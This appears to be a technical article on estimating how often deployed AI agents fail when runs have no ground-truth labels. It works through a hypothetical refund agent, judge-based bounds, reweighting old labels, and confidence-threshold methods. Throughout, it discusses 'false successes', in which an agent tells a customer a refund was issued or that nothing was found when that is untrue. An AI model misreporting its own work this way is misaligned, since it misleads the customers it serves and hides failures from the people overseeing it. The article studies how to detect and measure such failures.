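# Estimating the error rate of deployed AI agents without ground truth labels

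## The error rate of a deployed agent and why labels are missing

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling software tools and using the results to choose the next call, until it finishes or runs out of steps. Organizations deploy agents to answer customers, write code and process insurance claims. The error rate of a deployed agent is the share of its runs that fail. Computing it directly requires a ground truth label for every run, meaning a trustworthy record of whether the run succeeded. Most organizations don't have labels for every run, so they estimate the error rate from confidence scores, agreement and disagreement between models, human checks of a sample, other models that act as judges, or noisy signs that arrive later, such as complaints. The accuracy of each method depends on how well its underlying assumption holds.

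### Runs, failures and a refund agent

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, with all its messages, tool calls and results. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, call it a trajectory and write it as

τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where q is the instruction, a_t is the agent's action at step t, and o_t is what the environment returned, for instance a search result or a database reply. Each run has a label y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over N runs the error rate is the sum of (1 − y) divided by N, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

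A run's label depends on its result, not on the agent's account of it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A run is a false success when the agent reports that it completed the task but actually failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

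An invented deployment makes the problem concrete, and the main estimators will all have to face it. A retailer's refund agent makes 10,000 runs a week, of which 8,800 succeed and 1,200 fail. In 600 of the failures the agent tells the customer that it could not finish. In the other 600 it tells the customer that it has issued the refund, and it has not. The payment records lie with an outside processor, so the retailer's staff can look up a single case by hand but cannot match all 10,000 runs to payments. A manager who counts the admitted failures gets an error rate of 6%. The true rate is 12%. (An even split between admitted failures and false successes is realistic, being close to what Advani measured in simulated airline and retail service.)

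### What the 12% leaves unsaid

The 12% figure depends on several choices, starting with which runs to count. Suppose 2,000 of the week's runs were questions about opening hours, which the agent always gets right. Excluding them raises the error rate from 12% to 15%, though the agent has not changed. Someone must also decide whether to count test traffic and abandoned chats.

The population may also include runs beyond those already collected. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the fixed set is itself a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in the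 wider population. Similarly, labeling every run the refund agent made last week would give that week's error rate exactly, but next month's rate would still be uncertain, even if the mix of requests stayed the same. If the mix changes, the problem is distribution shift, which means that the agent's tasks in deployment differ from those used to tune the estimator.

The standard of success can affect an agent's measured error rate even more than the population does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, grades patches automatically by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would merge them. On average, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged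 by the maintainers than by the automated grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

That 24-point gap is already corrected for noise in the maintainers' verdicts. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers who had written which patch, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every score by the score of these human patches; without that step, the gap is about 35 points. Human labels therefore have their own error, and written rules can also mislabel a run. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's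 policy that gave the user a better result.

An agent's error rate can also be measured per step or per run, and the step rate alone does not determine the run rate. If each of ten steps fails 2% of the time, independently, and no later step repairs the damage, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of runs fail. Real steps are seldom independent, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step counterexample. Suppose both steps succeed only when the same fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the two rates predicts that a quarter of runs succeed, but half of them do. If step two instead succeeds only on tails, the step rates stay the same but no run succeeds. Agents also retry failed calls, so a run with a failed step may still succeed.

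Counting by customer instead of by run changes the error rate again. A customer who contacts the refund agent three times about one parcel, and gets the money on the third try, has had two failed runs but has no unsolved problem. A customer with three separate refunds needs all three to go right. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times out of three only about 42% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. All of these measures are legitimate, but for the refund agent the unit is the run.

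### Rates, rankings and alarms

The retailer might want to know how many runs failed last week, which ones failed, or whether failures are becoming more common. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another, though people often treat all three as one problem.

Some methods give each run a confidence score c between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if, among the runs that receive confidence c, a share c succeed. Calibration matters for estimating the error rate because the average of a calibrated score over all runs equals the accuracy, and one minus that average is the error rate. Finding the failed runs depends on discrimination, which researchers usually measure by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores above a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting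 half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here is a score that is calibrated and cannot rank:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | success | success | failure | 80% succeed |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

It implies an error rate of 20%, which is right. Its AUROC is 0.5, so an employee looking for the failed run might as well pick one at random. The next score, for the same five runs, has the opposite fault:

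| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | success | success | failure | 80% succeed |
| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The failed run has the lowest score, so the AUROC is 1 and the employee finds the failure immediately. But the average score implies an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 20%.

Both patterns appear in real agents, in a milder form. King and colleagues collected runs on the harder problems of SWE-bench Verified and scored them in several ways. One score was the probability that a second language model assigned to the agent's final action. It averaged 0.69, and 73% of the runs succeeded, so it would have put the error rate at 31% instead of the actual 27%. That estimate is usable, but the score's AUROC was 0.47, which means it separated successful runs from failed ones slightly worse than guessing.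 When the researchers instead asked a model how likely it was that the agent had succeeded, the AUROC rose to 0.66, but the typical gap between confidence and actual success grew from 0.10 to 0.18. On a benchmark of office workflows, where only 39% of runs succeeded, the same question produced a gap of 0.49.

The constant score of 0.80 is calibrated only because whoever set it already knew the success rate, and it would stay at 0.80 even if the agent got worse the next week. A biased measure can still detect change if its bias stays constant. If admitted failures always make up half of all failures, a rise from 600 to 900 a week means that the error rate has gone from 12% to 18%. But a new version of the model might report more of its failures, giving 900 admitted failures and 300 false successes, which would trigger an alarm even though the error rate was still 12%. Or false successes might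 double to 1,200 while admitted failures stay at 600, in which case the error rate would rise to 18% but the manager's chart would not change.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, accordingly lists detecting drift as a barrier separate from the lack of ground truth. Some shifts are visible without labels. The retailer can see from the currency column that more requests involve foreign currencies, but that column does not show whether the agent fails more often on those requests.

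Some methods return a verdict instead of a score. A judge is a language model that reads a run and classifies it as a success or failure. Its sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. Counting only admitted failures, as the manager does, is equivalent to using a judge that accepts every closing message as true. This judge has a sensitivity of 100%, since it passes all 8,800 successes, and a specificity of 50%, since it fails 600 of the 1,200 failures. Its verdicts are correct on 94% of runs, but they give an error rate of 6%, half the true rate of 12%.

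### Why nobody has the labels

The most obvious reason labels are missing is that checking runs by hand takes too much labor. If an employee needs six minutes to check one refund, checking a week's 10,000 runs takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Most teams still rely on human checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of deployed systems, found that 74% of the teams that described their evaluation methods had people verify outputs. Three quarters of the case studies had no benchmark set of curated tasks with expected answers, and some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labeling data to build one. King and colleagues point out that labeled runs also become outdated when the agent, its model or its tools change, so the labeling has to be repeated.

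Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only later. The insurance agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* get feedback from real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. A customer served by the refund agent may not notice the missing money until the next card statement comes, and by then the retailer may have replaced the model.

Other tasks never have a reference answer. Two experts may disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive, and Anthropic notes that the right answer can change as the underlying material changes. Coding agents are unusually easy to evaluate because compilers and test suites give fast feedback, though METR's maintainers show how much that feedback can miss.

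The fact that determines whether the agent made an error may also be missing from the log. The retailer's log holds the agent's messages and tool calls, but the payment processor's system records whether the money moved. Asking customers is only a limited help. A participant in the NIST workshops remarked that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests, or to answer only when they are unhappy. A customer who has just heard from the refund agent that the money is on its way has no reason yet to be unhappy, even if the refund has failed.

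### Why ordinary monitoring does not fill the gap

Companies that run software at scale already monitor it, but their dashboards can look healthy while an agent gives wrong answers. Rao and colleagues separate operational monitoring, which tracks whether the service is up and consistent through measures such as uptime, response times and exception counts, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains that common monitoring tools count a request as a success if the server returns status 200, the web's standard code for "OK", within an acceptable time. A well-formatted reply containing an invented answer passes that test. Schema checks, which verify that a reply has the right fields and data types, would also miss the error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026)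 reports an experiment with deliberately planted faults of this kind, in which 13% to 18% of runs ended in a silent failure in systems without a verification step.

An agent's errors often start in a tool rather than in the model. In *SilentProbe*, Li (2026) sent deliberately faulty requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When a request broke a rule that the service had published in machine-checkable form, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only as a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, with the service returning a normal-looking response like that for a valid search with no matches. Agents working with such responses noticed the problem in 12% of cases and wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find in 41%.

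Even an explicit error can be hidden by the time the output reaches the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one agent system, describes a logging bug that saved an error page where the system expected news. The model read the error text, wrote an industry analysis about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Software counted the delivery as normal, so catching the error required a reader who could tell that the crisis never happened. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that, in Microsoft's incident records, people rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. These figures cover only incidents that somebody eventually detected, and they include slowdowns and failed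 deployments as well as wrong output, so they are little help in estimating how many individual wrong answers go unnoticed.

The refund agent's dashboard can show a healthy server, a valid schema and no exceptions for all 10,000 runs. Searching the closing messages will find the 600 failures that the agent admitted. The 600 false successes are harder to find because they are among the 9,400 runs that end with a confirmation. The dashboard could look exactly the same in a week when every confirmation was true, and collecting more unlabeled runs cannot by itself resolve this ambiguity.

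## What unlabeled outputs can reveal about an error rate

Without further assumptions, an agent's unlabeled outputs are compatible with any error rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for language models that classify items with no recorded true class. Their example is toxic text, but the proof also applies to judges that pass or fail an agent's runs. They also worked out how much the range of possible error rates narrows when something is known about the judge's quality.

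### Why every rate fits the verdicts

Let θ be the agent's accuracy, and let u stand for whatever the retailer can see about a run, such as one judge's verdict or the verdicts of several. Write q₁(u) for the share of successful runs that show u, and q₀(u) for the share of failed runs that show it. The share of all runs that show u is then

p(u) = θ q₁(u) + (1 − θ) q₀(u)

The retailer can measure p(u) as precisely as it likes by collecting more runs, but it cannot measure anything on the right side without labels to separate successes from failures. Suppose the verdicts are unrelated to success, so that q₁ and q₀ both equal p. The right side becomes θp(u) + (1 − θ)p(u), which equals p(u) for any θ, so every accuracy from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly. Statisticians say that the accuracy is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

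A useless judge is an extreme case, but better judges leave the same ambiguity. The manager's count of admitted failures, for instance, passes 94% of the refund agent's runs, and any of these situations would produce that number:

| Error rate | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | All runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | (none exist) | 94% |
| 6% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| 12% | 100% | 50% | 94% |
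| 50% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The row with 12% is the true one, but the manager has no way of telling that from the verdicts.

### More judges, more prompts and more runs

Suppose the retailer now uses three judges and asks each of them five differently worded questions about every run. The 15 verdicts on each run can form 32,768 patterns, but the same equation applies, and it still has a solution in which each pattern is equally common among successes and failures. Even near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, since all three judges might accept any polite confirmation. Agreement would be informative if the judges made their mistakes independently, but Chen and colleagues do not assume this because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures.

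Assuming that successful runs get more passes than failed ones seems safe but adds little. The usual formal version requires only that successful runs get at least as many passes on average, so it allows equal numbers and doesn't rule out the useless judge. Neither do stronger versions that compare the whole distribution of passes instead of its average. Ruling out exact equality barely helps, because the difference could still be tiny. Suppose the retailer somehow knows that its judge passes at least 95% of successes and at most 93% of failures, one point either side of the overall 94%. A formula in the same paper then puts the agent's accuracy anywhere between 14% and 99%. The size of the difference matters, and unlabeled verdicts contain no information about it.

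The paper's theorem on confidence intervals rules out a statistical way around the problem. Suppose a method computes a 95% confidence interval for accuracy from unlabeled verdicts alone, and the interval must be valid however the verdicts relate to the truth. The same verdicts could come from an agent that always fails or from one that always succeeds. The interval must contain 0 at least 95% of the time in the first case and 1 at least 95% of the time in the second. Therefore, for any number of runs, it must contain both, and so cover the whole range from 0 to 1, at least 90% of the time.

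So a narrow interval for the error rate always rests on some further assumption, stated or not. An ordinary 95% interval around the manager's 6% is about 5.5% to 6.5%. That is a good interval for the rate of admitted failures, but a million more runs would only narrow it around that rate, which is not the error rate.

### Bounds from a judge of known quality

Information about the judge's sensitivity and specificity makes the verdicts useful. Write w for the judge's pass rate, s for its sensitivity and t for its specificity. The judge passes a share s of the successes and a share 1 − t of the failures, so

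w = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

Suppose the retailer doesn't know s and t but has good grounds, usually from a set of labeled runs, to believe that s is at least a and t is at least b. The passes that go to successful runs make up at least θa of all runs. Hence w ≥ θa, which gives θ ≤ w/a. For the other side, w is largest when the judge passes every success and as many failures as b allows. Hence w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which rearranges to θ ≥ (w + b − 1)/b. Together, and cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary:

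(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

For the refund agent, w is 0.94. Suppose the retailer can justify assuming a sensitivity of at least 0.95 and a specificity of at least 0.5. Accuracy is then between 0.44/0.5 = 0.88 and 0.94/0.95, or about 0.989, so the error rate is between about 1.1% and 12%.

The upper end of that range simplifies to (1 − w)/b, so if the judge catches at least half of all failures, there can be at most twice as many failures as it flagged. This bound is very sensitive to b. With b = 0.3, the error rate could be as high as 20%, and with b at 0.06 or below, the data place no upper limit on it. The true rate of 12% is at the top of the range because this judge's specificity is exactly 0.5. If the retailer had claimed b = 0.6, it would have reported a maximum of 10%, which is below the true rate.

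For pass-or-fail verdicts, these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, because every accuracy within them fits both the pass rate and the two guarantees. Graded scores can give tighter bounds. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that answers the same question five times, with a true share of positives of 65% and both guarantees set at 0.7. The bounds ran from 38% to 81% when calculated from only the average number of positive answers, and from 48% to 78% when calculated from the full distribution of counts.

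Guarantees can also apply to particular groups of runs. If at least 95% of the refund agent's admitted failures are real failures, then the error rate is at least 0.95 × 6%, or 5.7%. If at least 90% of its confirmations are true, then accuracy is at least 0.90 × 94%, or 84.6%, so the error rate is at most 15.4%. The second guarantee is more useful for this agent but harder to obtain, because someone has to look up payments.

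The paper's real-data example uses 1,000 model responses that experts had labeled, 65% of them as toxic. The judges were three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, with sensitivities of 0.80, 0.66 and 0.35. Combining the bounds from all three put the toxic share between 50% and 71%. GPT-4 alone gave the same range, so adding the two weaker models did not narrow it. Replacing the measured sensitivities and specificities with cautious lower limits widened the range to 47% to 74%. When the analysis used only the number of toxic votes, not which models cast them, the range was 35% to 73%. An organization that runs several judges should therefore record which judge gave each verdict.

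All of this assumes that a and b hold for the runs under study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites, without rerunning it, an earlier analysis of three judges of web-agent runs. Between the shortest and longest thirds of runs, one judge's sensitivity fell from 0.84 to 0.18, and the other two judges' sensitivities fell from 0.88 to 0.36 and 0.48. A guarantee obtained on short runs would be false on long ones, and so would the bounds.

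### Reusing old labels

Many decisions need a single number, and a retailer that labeled some runs last month may hope to get one from them. The standard technique is importance weighting, which counts each old run more or less heavily so that the old mix of runs matches the new one. If x is what the retailer can see about a run, p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the shares of runs with that feature, and y is 1 for a success, then

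new error rate = average over old runs of (p_new(x)/p_old(x)) × (1 − y)

Reweighting the old runs is exact if the chance of success given x has not changed, and if the old runs include every x that occurs in the new ones. Suppose that last month 20% of the refund agent's chats were long and 40% of those failed, while 5% of the short chats failed. Failed long chats were then 8% of all chats and failed short chats were 4%, for an error rate of 12%. This month 40% of chats are long, so each old long chat gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each old short chat gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The estimated error rate is 2 × 8% + 0.75 × 4%, or 19%.

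The technique can work well. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict how four CodeLlama models would score on coding benchmarks, by reweighting their results on other benchmarks according to the wording of the prompts. Across nine benchmarks, the predicted code correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average. However, the models and the meaning of each prompt stayed fixed throughout, which a retailer can't count on.

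Alternatively, customers may not have changed, and chats may be longer because the agent fails more often and people argue when it does. In that case, the share of long chats among failures and the share among successes stay the same as last month, when two thirds of failures and about 14% of successes were long. For 40% of all chats to be long this month, about half of all runs must have failed. The same labels and logs give an error rate of 19% under the first assumption and about 50% under this one.

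Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this difficulty is general. They showed that complete knowledge of the labeled old data and the unlabeled new data, plus the assumptions made about the shift, is enough to recover an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if it determines the probability of each label given each new input.

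The proof starts with two different rules linking inputs to correct labels, both consistent with everything known. Wherever the rules disagree, a classifier can pick the label that is less probable under the first rule than under the second. Its error is higher if the first rule is true, but the available data are identical either way, so they cannot determine the error. Estimating the error is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since anyone who knew the probability of each label could build it. A method may still work for particular agents and particular kinds of change, but the theorem shows that no method works for all of them. This limit also applies to the confidence-threshold method that the same paper proposes.

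*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how inaccurate an estimate can be when it rests on the wrong assumption. The experiment used an ordinary classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The researchers lowered recorded listening activity either by including more customers who really listened less or by breaking a database join so that half the customers appeared to have no activity. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, without new labels. Importance weighting missed the true score by 0.01 when the customers had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that performance had not changed would have missed by only 0.09. A method designed for recording faults missed by 0.41 for the changed customers and by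 0.05 for the broken join.

### Changes that the log does not show

An agent's chance of success on a given request can change when something outside the request changes. *Beyond Reweighting*, a 2024 paper on generalizing estimated effects to new populations, notes that the assumption of a stable conditional distribution often fails in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses agents that fail when a database returns its columns in a different order, even though the user's request is the same. In other cases the correct action changes. The benchmark in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) alters rules, permissions or resources partway through a series of tasks. For example, its carbon-credit environment changes the allocation policy starting with the 25th task. If the retailer shortened its return window from 60 days to 30, an agent following the old policy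 would start to fail on requests that look exactly like last month's successes. Importance weighting would give all those requests a weight of about 1, so the estimated error rate would stay about the same.

Sometimes the relevant difference is in the text, but the model used to compute the weights does not represent it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested GPT-4.1 on competition problems from the MATH dataset and on two sets of altered versions. They estimated its performance on the altered problems with a doubly robust method, which combines importance weights with a model that predicts the loss. The method gives correct estimates if either part is right. Its estimates were too optimistic for both sets, and further off for the set that changed the logic of the problems. Most of the simpler text models used for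 the weights could barely distinguish those harder problems from the originals, so the weights corrected little of the error.

The proposed remedy is a bound similar to the one for judges. The data determine how well the visible features predict the loss and how much the two sets overlap. The analyst must assume how strongly the hidden variables affect the loss and the shift, and how closely those two effects are related. As the assumed strength increases, the worst-case estimate gets worse and eventually reaches the true performance. One way to choose a plausible strength is to hide some of the available features and measure how much the estimate worsens.

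New kinds of input cause a further problem. If the retailer starts to accept gift-card refunds and has no labeled examples of them, p_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains, the old data do not define a probability of success for such inputs. The estimate should then be a range. Ameur and colleagues correct a judge's verdicts separately for each kind of run that has labels, and allow any accuracy from 0 to 1 for the others. In their worked example, kinds without labels make up 20% of runs, and overall accuracy lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true accuracy is 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs instead gives 43.1%, which is outside the range.

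Sorting runs into more specific kinds makes it more plausible that the success rate within each kind has stayed the same, but it also leaves more kinds without labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, defined by length, task family and number of tool calls, and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each. The kinds that met this requirement covered an average of 21% of the new runs with 600 labels and about 80% with 4,800.

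### Calibration, independence and random samples

The average of a calibrated confidence score also gives a single number, but the retailer can check calibration only on labeled runs and must assume that it carries over to the rest. Garg and colleagues tested this assumption with image classifiers whose confidence was calibrated on familiar data. On a benchmark of living things, average confidence missed the true accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the new images showed the same subgroups as the training data, and by 26 points when they showed new subgroups of the same classes. The refund agent could lose its calibration even if its inputs didn't change. For example, if the payment processor started rejecting refunds to expired cards without returning an error, the agent would make more mistakes with the same confidence as before.

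Another option is to assume that several judges err independently, given a run's true result. With two judges, there are five unknowns (the agent's accuracy and each judge's sensitivity and specificity) but only three observable quantities (each judge's pass rate and the rate at which both judges pass a run). With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven observable quantities, and the equations have a unique solution if every judge is better than guessing and the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating raters' error rates without labels uses the same assumption.

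The toxicity data strongly violate the independence assumption. Given the three models' sensitivities, independent errors would have led all three to miss the same toxic response about 4.5% of the time, but this happened 14.2% of the time. All three should have wrongly flagged the same harmless response about 0.3% of the time, but they did so 4.3% of the time. Anyone who assumed independence would have mistaken many of these shared errors for reliable verdicts.

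Labeling a random sample of this week's runs avoids assumptions about how the agent, the judge or the mix of requests behaves. Because the retailer controls the selection, it can give every run a known chance of being chosen, which makes the estimate unbiased. In the simulation with 48 kinds of runs, correcting the judge separately for each kind with 4,800 labels from elsewhere gave estimates that missed the true accuracy by 7.7 points on average. Estimates that combined the judge with labels for a random 12% of the new runs missed by about 2 points, though Ameur and colleagues do not report how many labels that was.

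The sample must be random, however. If employees check only the runs that customers complain about, they will miss the failures that customers have not noticed. The labels must also be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when analysts treat people's mistaken labels as the truth, they measure only how well a judge agrees with those people. Mistaken labels also distort the estimated error rate, even when the sample is random. If the retailer's auditors overlook a quarter of the failures they examine, perhaps because a refund marked as pending looks like one that went through, they will put the error rate at about 9% instead of 12%. Analysts can correct for this if they know how often the auditors are wrong, which requires checking some of the same runs more carefully.

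## Estimating error from a classifier's confidence

Labeling even a random sample takes time, whereas getting a model's confidence scores takes almost no extra work, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the error rate from those scores. They have worked mainly with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier predicts the most probable class, and its confidence c is the probability of that class. An agent's confidence is harder to define, but we assume for now that the refund agent produces one score per run.

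### Three estimators

The aim is to estimate the error rate on new, unlabeled inputs, known as the target data. Average confidence (AC) takes the scores at face value:

estimated error = 1 − average target confidence

This is exact if the scores are calibrated on the target data. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, however, so the estimate is usually too low. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found average confidence unreliable on its own and proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which also uses source data, meaning older inputs with labels:

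estimated error = source error + (average source confidence − average target confidence)

If confidence drops by three points, the estimated error rises by three points. DoC is exact if the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets. If the classifier is more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as often happens, DoC underestimates the error.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is the method that Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their proof that no estimator works for every kind of shift. It has three steps:

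1. Measure the classifier's error on the source data.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source scores below t equals that error.
3. Report the share of target scores below t as the estimated target error.

A small example shows how much the three estimates can differ. The classifier got the two lowest-scoring of the ten source inputs wrong, so the source error is 20%.

| Data | Confidence scores | Average |
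|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Target | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 | 0.93 |

AC estimates a target error of 7%. DoC adds the two-point drop in confidence to the 20% source error and estimates 22%. ATC sets a threshold that leaves two source scores below it, to match the source error. Any threshold between 0.90 and 0.94 does this, and four of the ten target scores also fall below it, so ATC estimates 40%. If the classifier got exactly those four inputs wrong, the true target error is 40% and only ATC's estimate is correct.

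ATC can work even with badly inflated scores because it uses only the order of the scores. If the classifier were even more overconfident, with every score moved halfway toward 1 so that 0.90 became 0.95, AC's error estimate would fall to 3.5% and DoC's to 21%. ATC's estimate would stay at 40% because its threshold would move with the scores.

Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one constant chosen using the source data. With two classes, this doesn't change how examples rank by confidence, so it doesn't change the ATC estimate. With more than two classes, it can change both.

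### What must stay stable

ATC does not need every failure to score below the threshold. Let A be the share of runs that fail but score above t, and B the share that succeed but score below it. The runs below t are all the failures except A, plus B, so

ATC estimate = true error − A + B

On the source data, the choice of t makes A equal to B. The estimate for the target data is right only if A and B are equal there too, though both may be larger or smaller than on the source data.

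Suppose the retailer labeled 1,000 older runs of the refund agent and found 70 failures, of which the agent had admitted 60. The other 10 were false successes with high scores. The retailer sets the threshold so that 70 runs fall below it, made up of the 60 admitted failures and 10 successes. The 10 failures above the threshold and the 10 successes below it cancel out.

This week the same threshold divides the 10,000 runs as follows:

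| | Below threshold | Above threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Successes | 100 | 8,700 | 8,800 |
| All runs | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

ATC estimates an error rate of 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate is too low because 600 failures scored above the threshold and only 100 successes scored below it, a difference of 500 runs, or 5% of the total. ATC would have given 12% only if 600 successes had scored below the threshold.

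Between the two periods, false successes rose from 1% of runs to 6%. If the agent is as confident in a false success as in a real one, the scores can have the same distribution in both periods, and then no formula that uses only the scores could detect the change. In that case DoC also gives 7%, and AC gives the same figure as before.

ATC is more accurate when the mix of runs changes but the scores and failures within each kind of run do not. Suppose the high-scoring failures and low-scoring successes are equal in number and all occur in long chats. If long chats become twice as common, both numbers double, so they still cancel and ATC's estimate remains exact.

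Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified classifier with two features. One feature always indicates the correct class, while the other usually does but sometimes misleads, as the background of a photograph might. The classifier's mistakes and its scores below the threshold all come from examples where the second feature misleads. If only the share of these examples changes, the estimated error and the true error rise and fall together. But when the researchers narrowed the range of the reliable feature in the target data, wrong predictions above the threshold outnumbered right ones below it, so ATC overestimated accuracy.

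ATC's estimate has sampling error even without shift. With n source labels, the paper guarantees with 95% probability that ATC will overestimate the error by no more than 2√(ln 80 / 2n) on new data of the same kind. This limit is 9.4 percentage points for 1,000 labels and 3 points for 10,000. The guarantee is loose, since ordinary sampling error on a 7% failure rate is about 1.6 points with 1,000 labels.

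### How ATC performed in 2022

The original experiments covered photographs, satellite images, microscope images of cells, handwritten digits and two kinds of text. Some target sets were corrupted copies of the source images, made with 19 effects such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. Others came from new sources, including sketches, later satellite photographs and reviews by different customers. The researchers used the target labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for some of these tests after temperature scaling. The ATC column uses the version based on maximum confidence.

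| Data and shift | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images, later years and various regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Digits, other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, grouped by identity mentioned | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
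| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error varied widely. A miss of two points would be good enough for many decisions, but the 14.5-point miss on subgroups absent from the training data would be too large. The gains were also smaller on the two text datasets, which are the closest of these tests to a customer-service agent. Temperature scaling helped AC much more than ATC. On satellite images, it reduced AC's average miss from 33.5 points to 12.8, and ATC's from 3.1 to 2.7.

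Even the ranking of the methods depends on the classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on digits with a different small network, tested at several stages of training. AC's estimates were off by 2.0 points and ATC's by 10.3, the reverse of the 2022 ranking. A retailer therefore cannot assume that the best method in a published table will be best for its own agent.

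### The spread of predictions

AC, DoC and ATC do not account for which classes the classifier predicts. Deng, Suh and colleagues (*Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, 2023) noticed that a classifier often puts too many inputs into a few classes when it handles unfamiliar data badly. It may do so with high confidence, in which case the average confidence does not reveal the problem. They proposed a score that is higher when predictions are both confident and spread across the classes.

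To compute it, write the probabilities for N inputs and K classes as a matrix P, with one row per input. The nuclear norm ‖P‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible value gives

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(N, K) × N)

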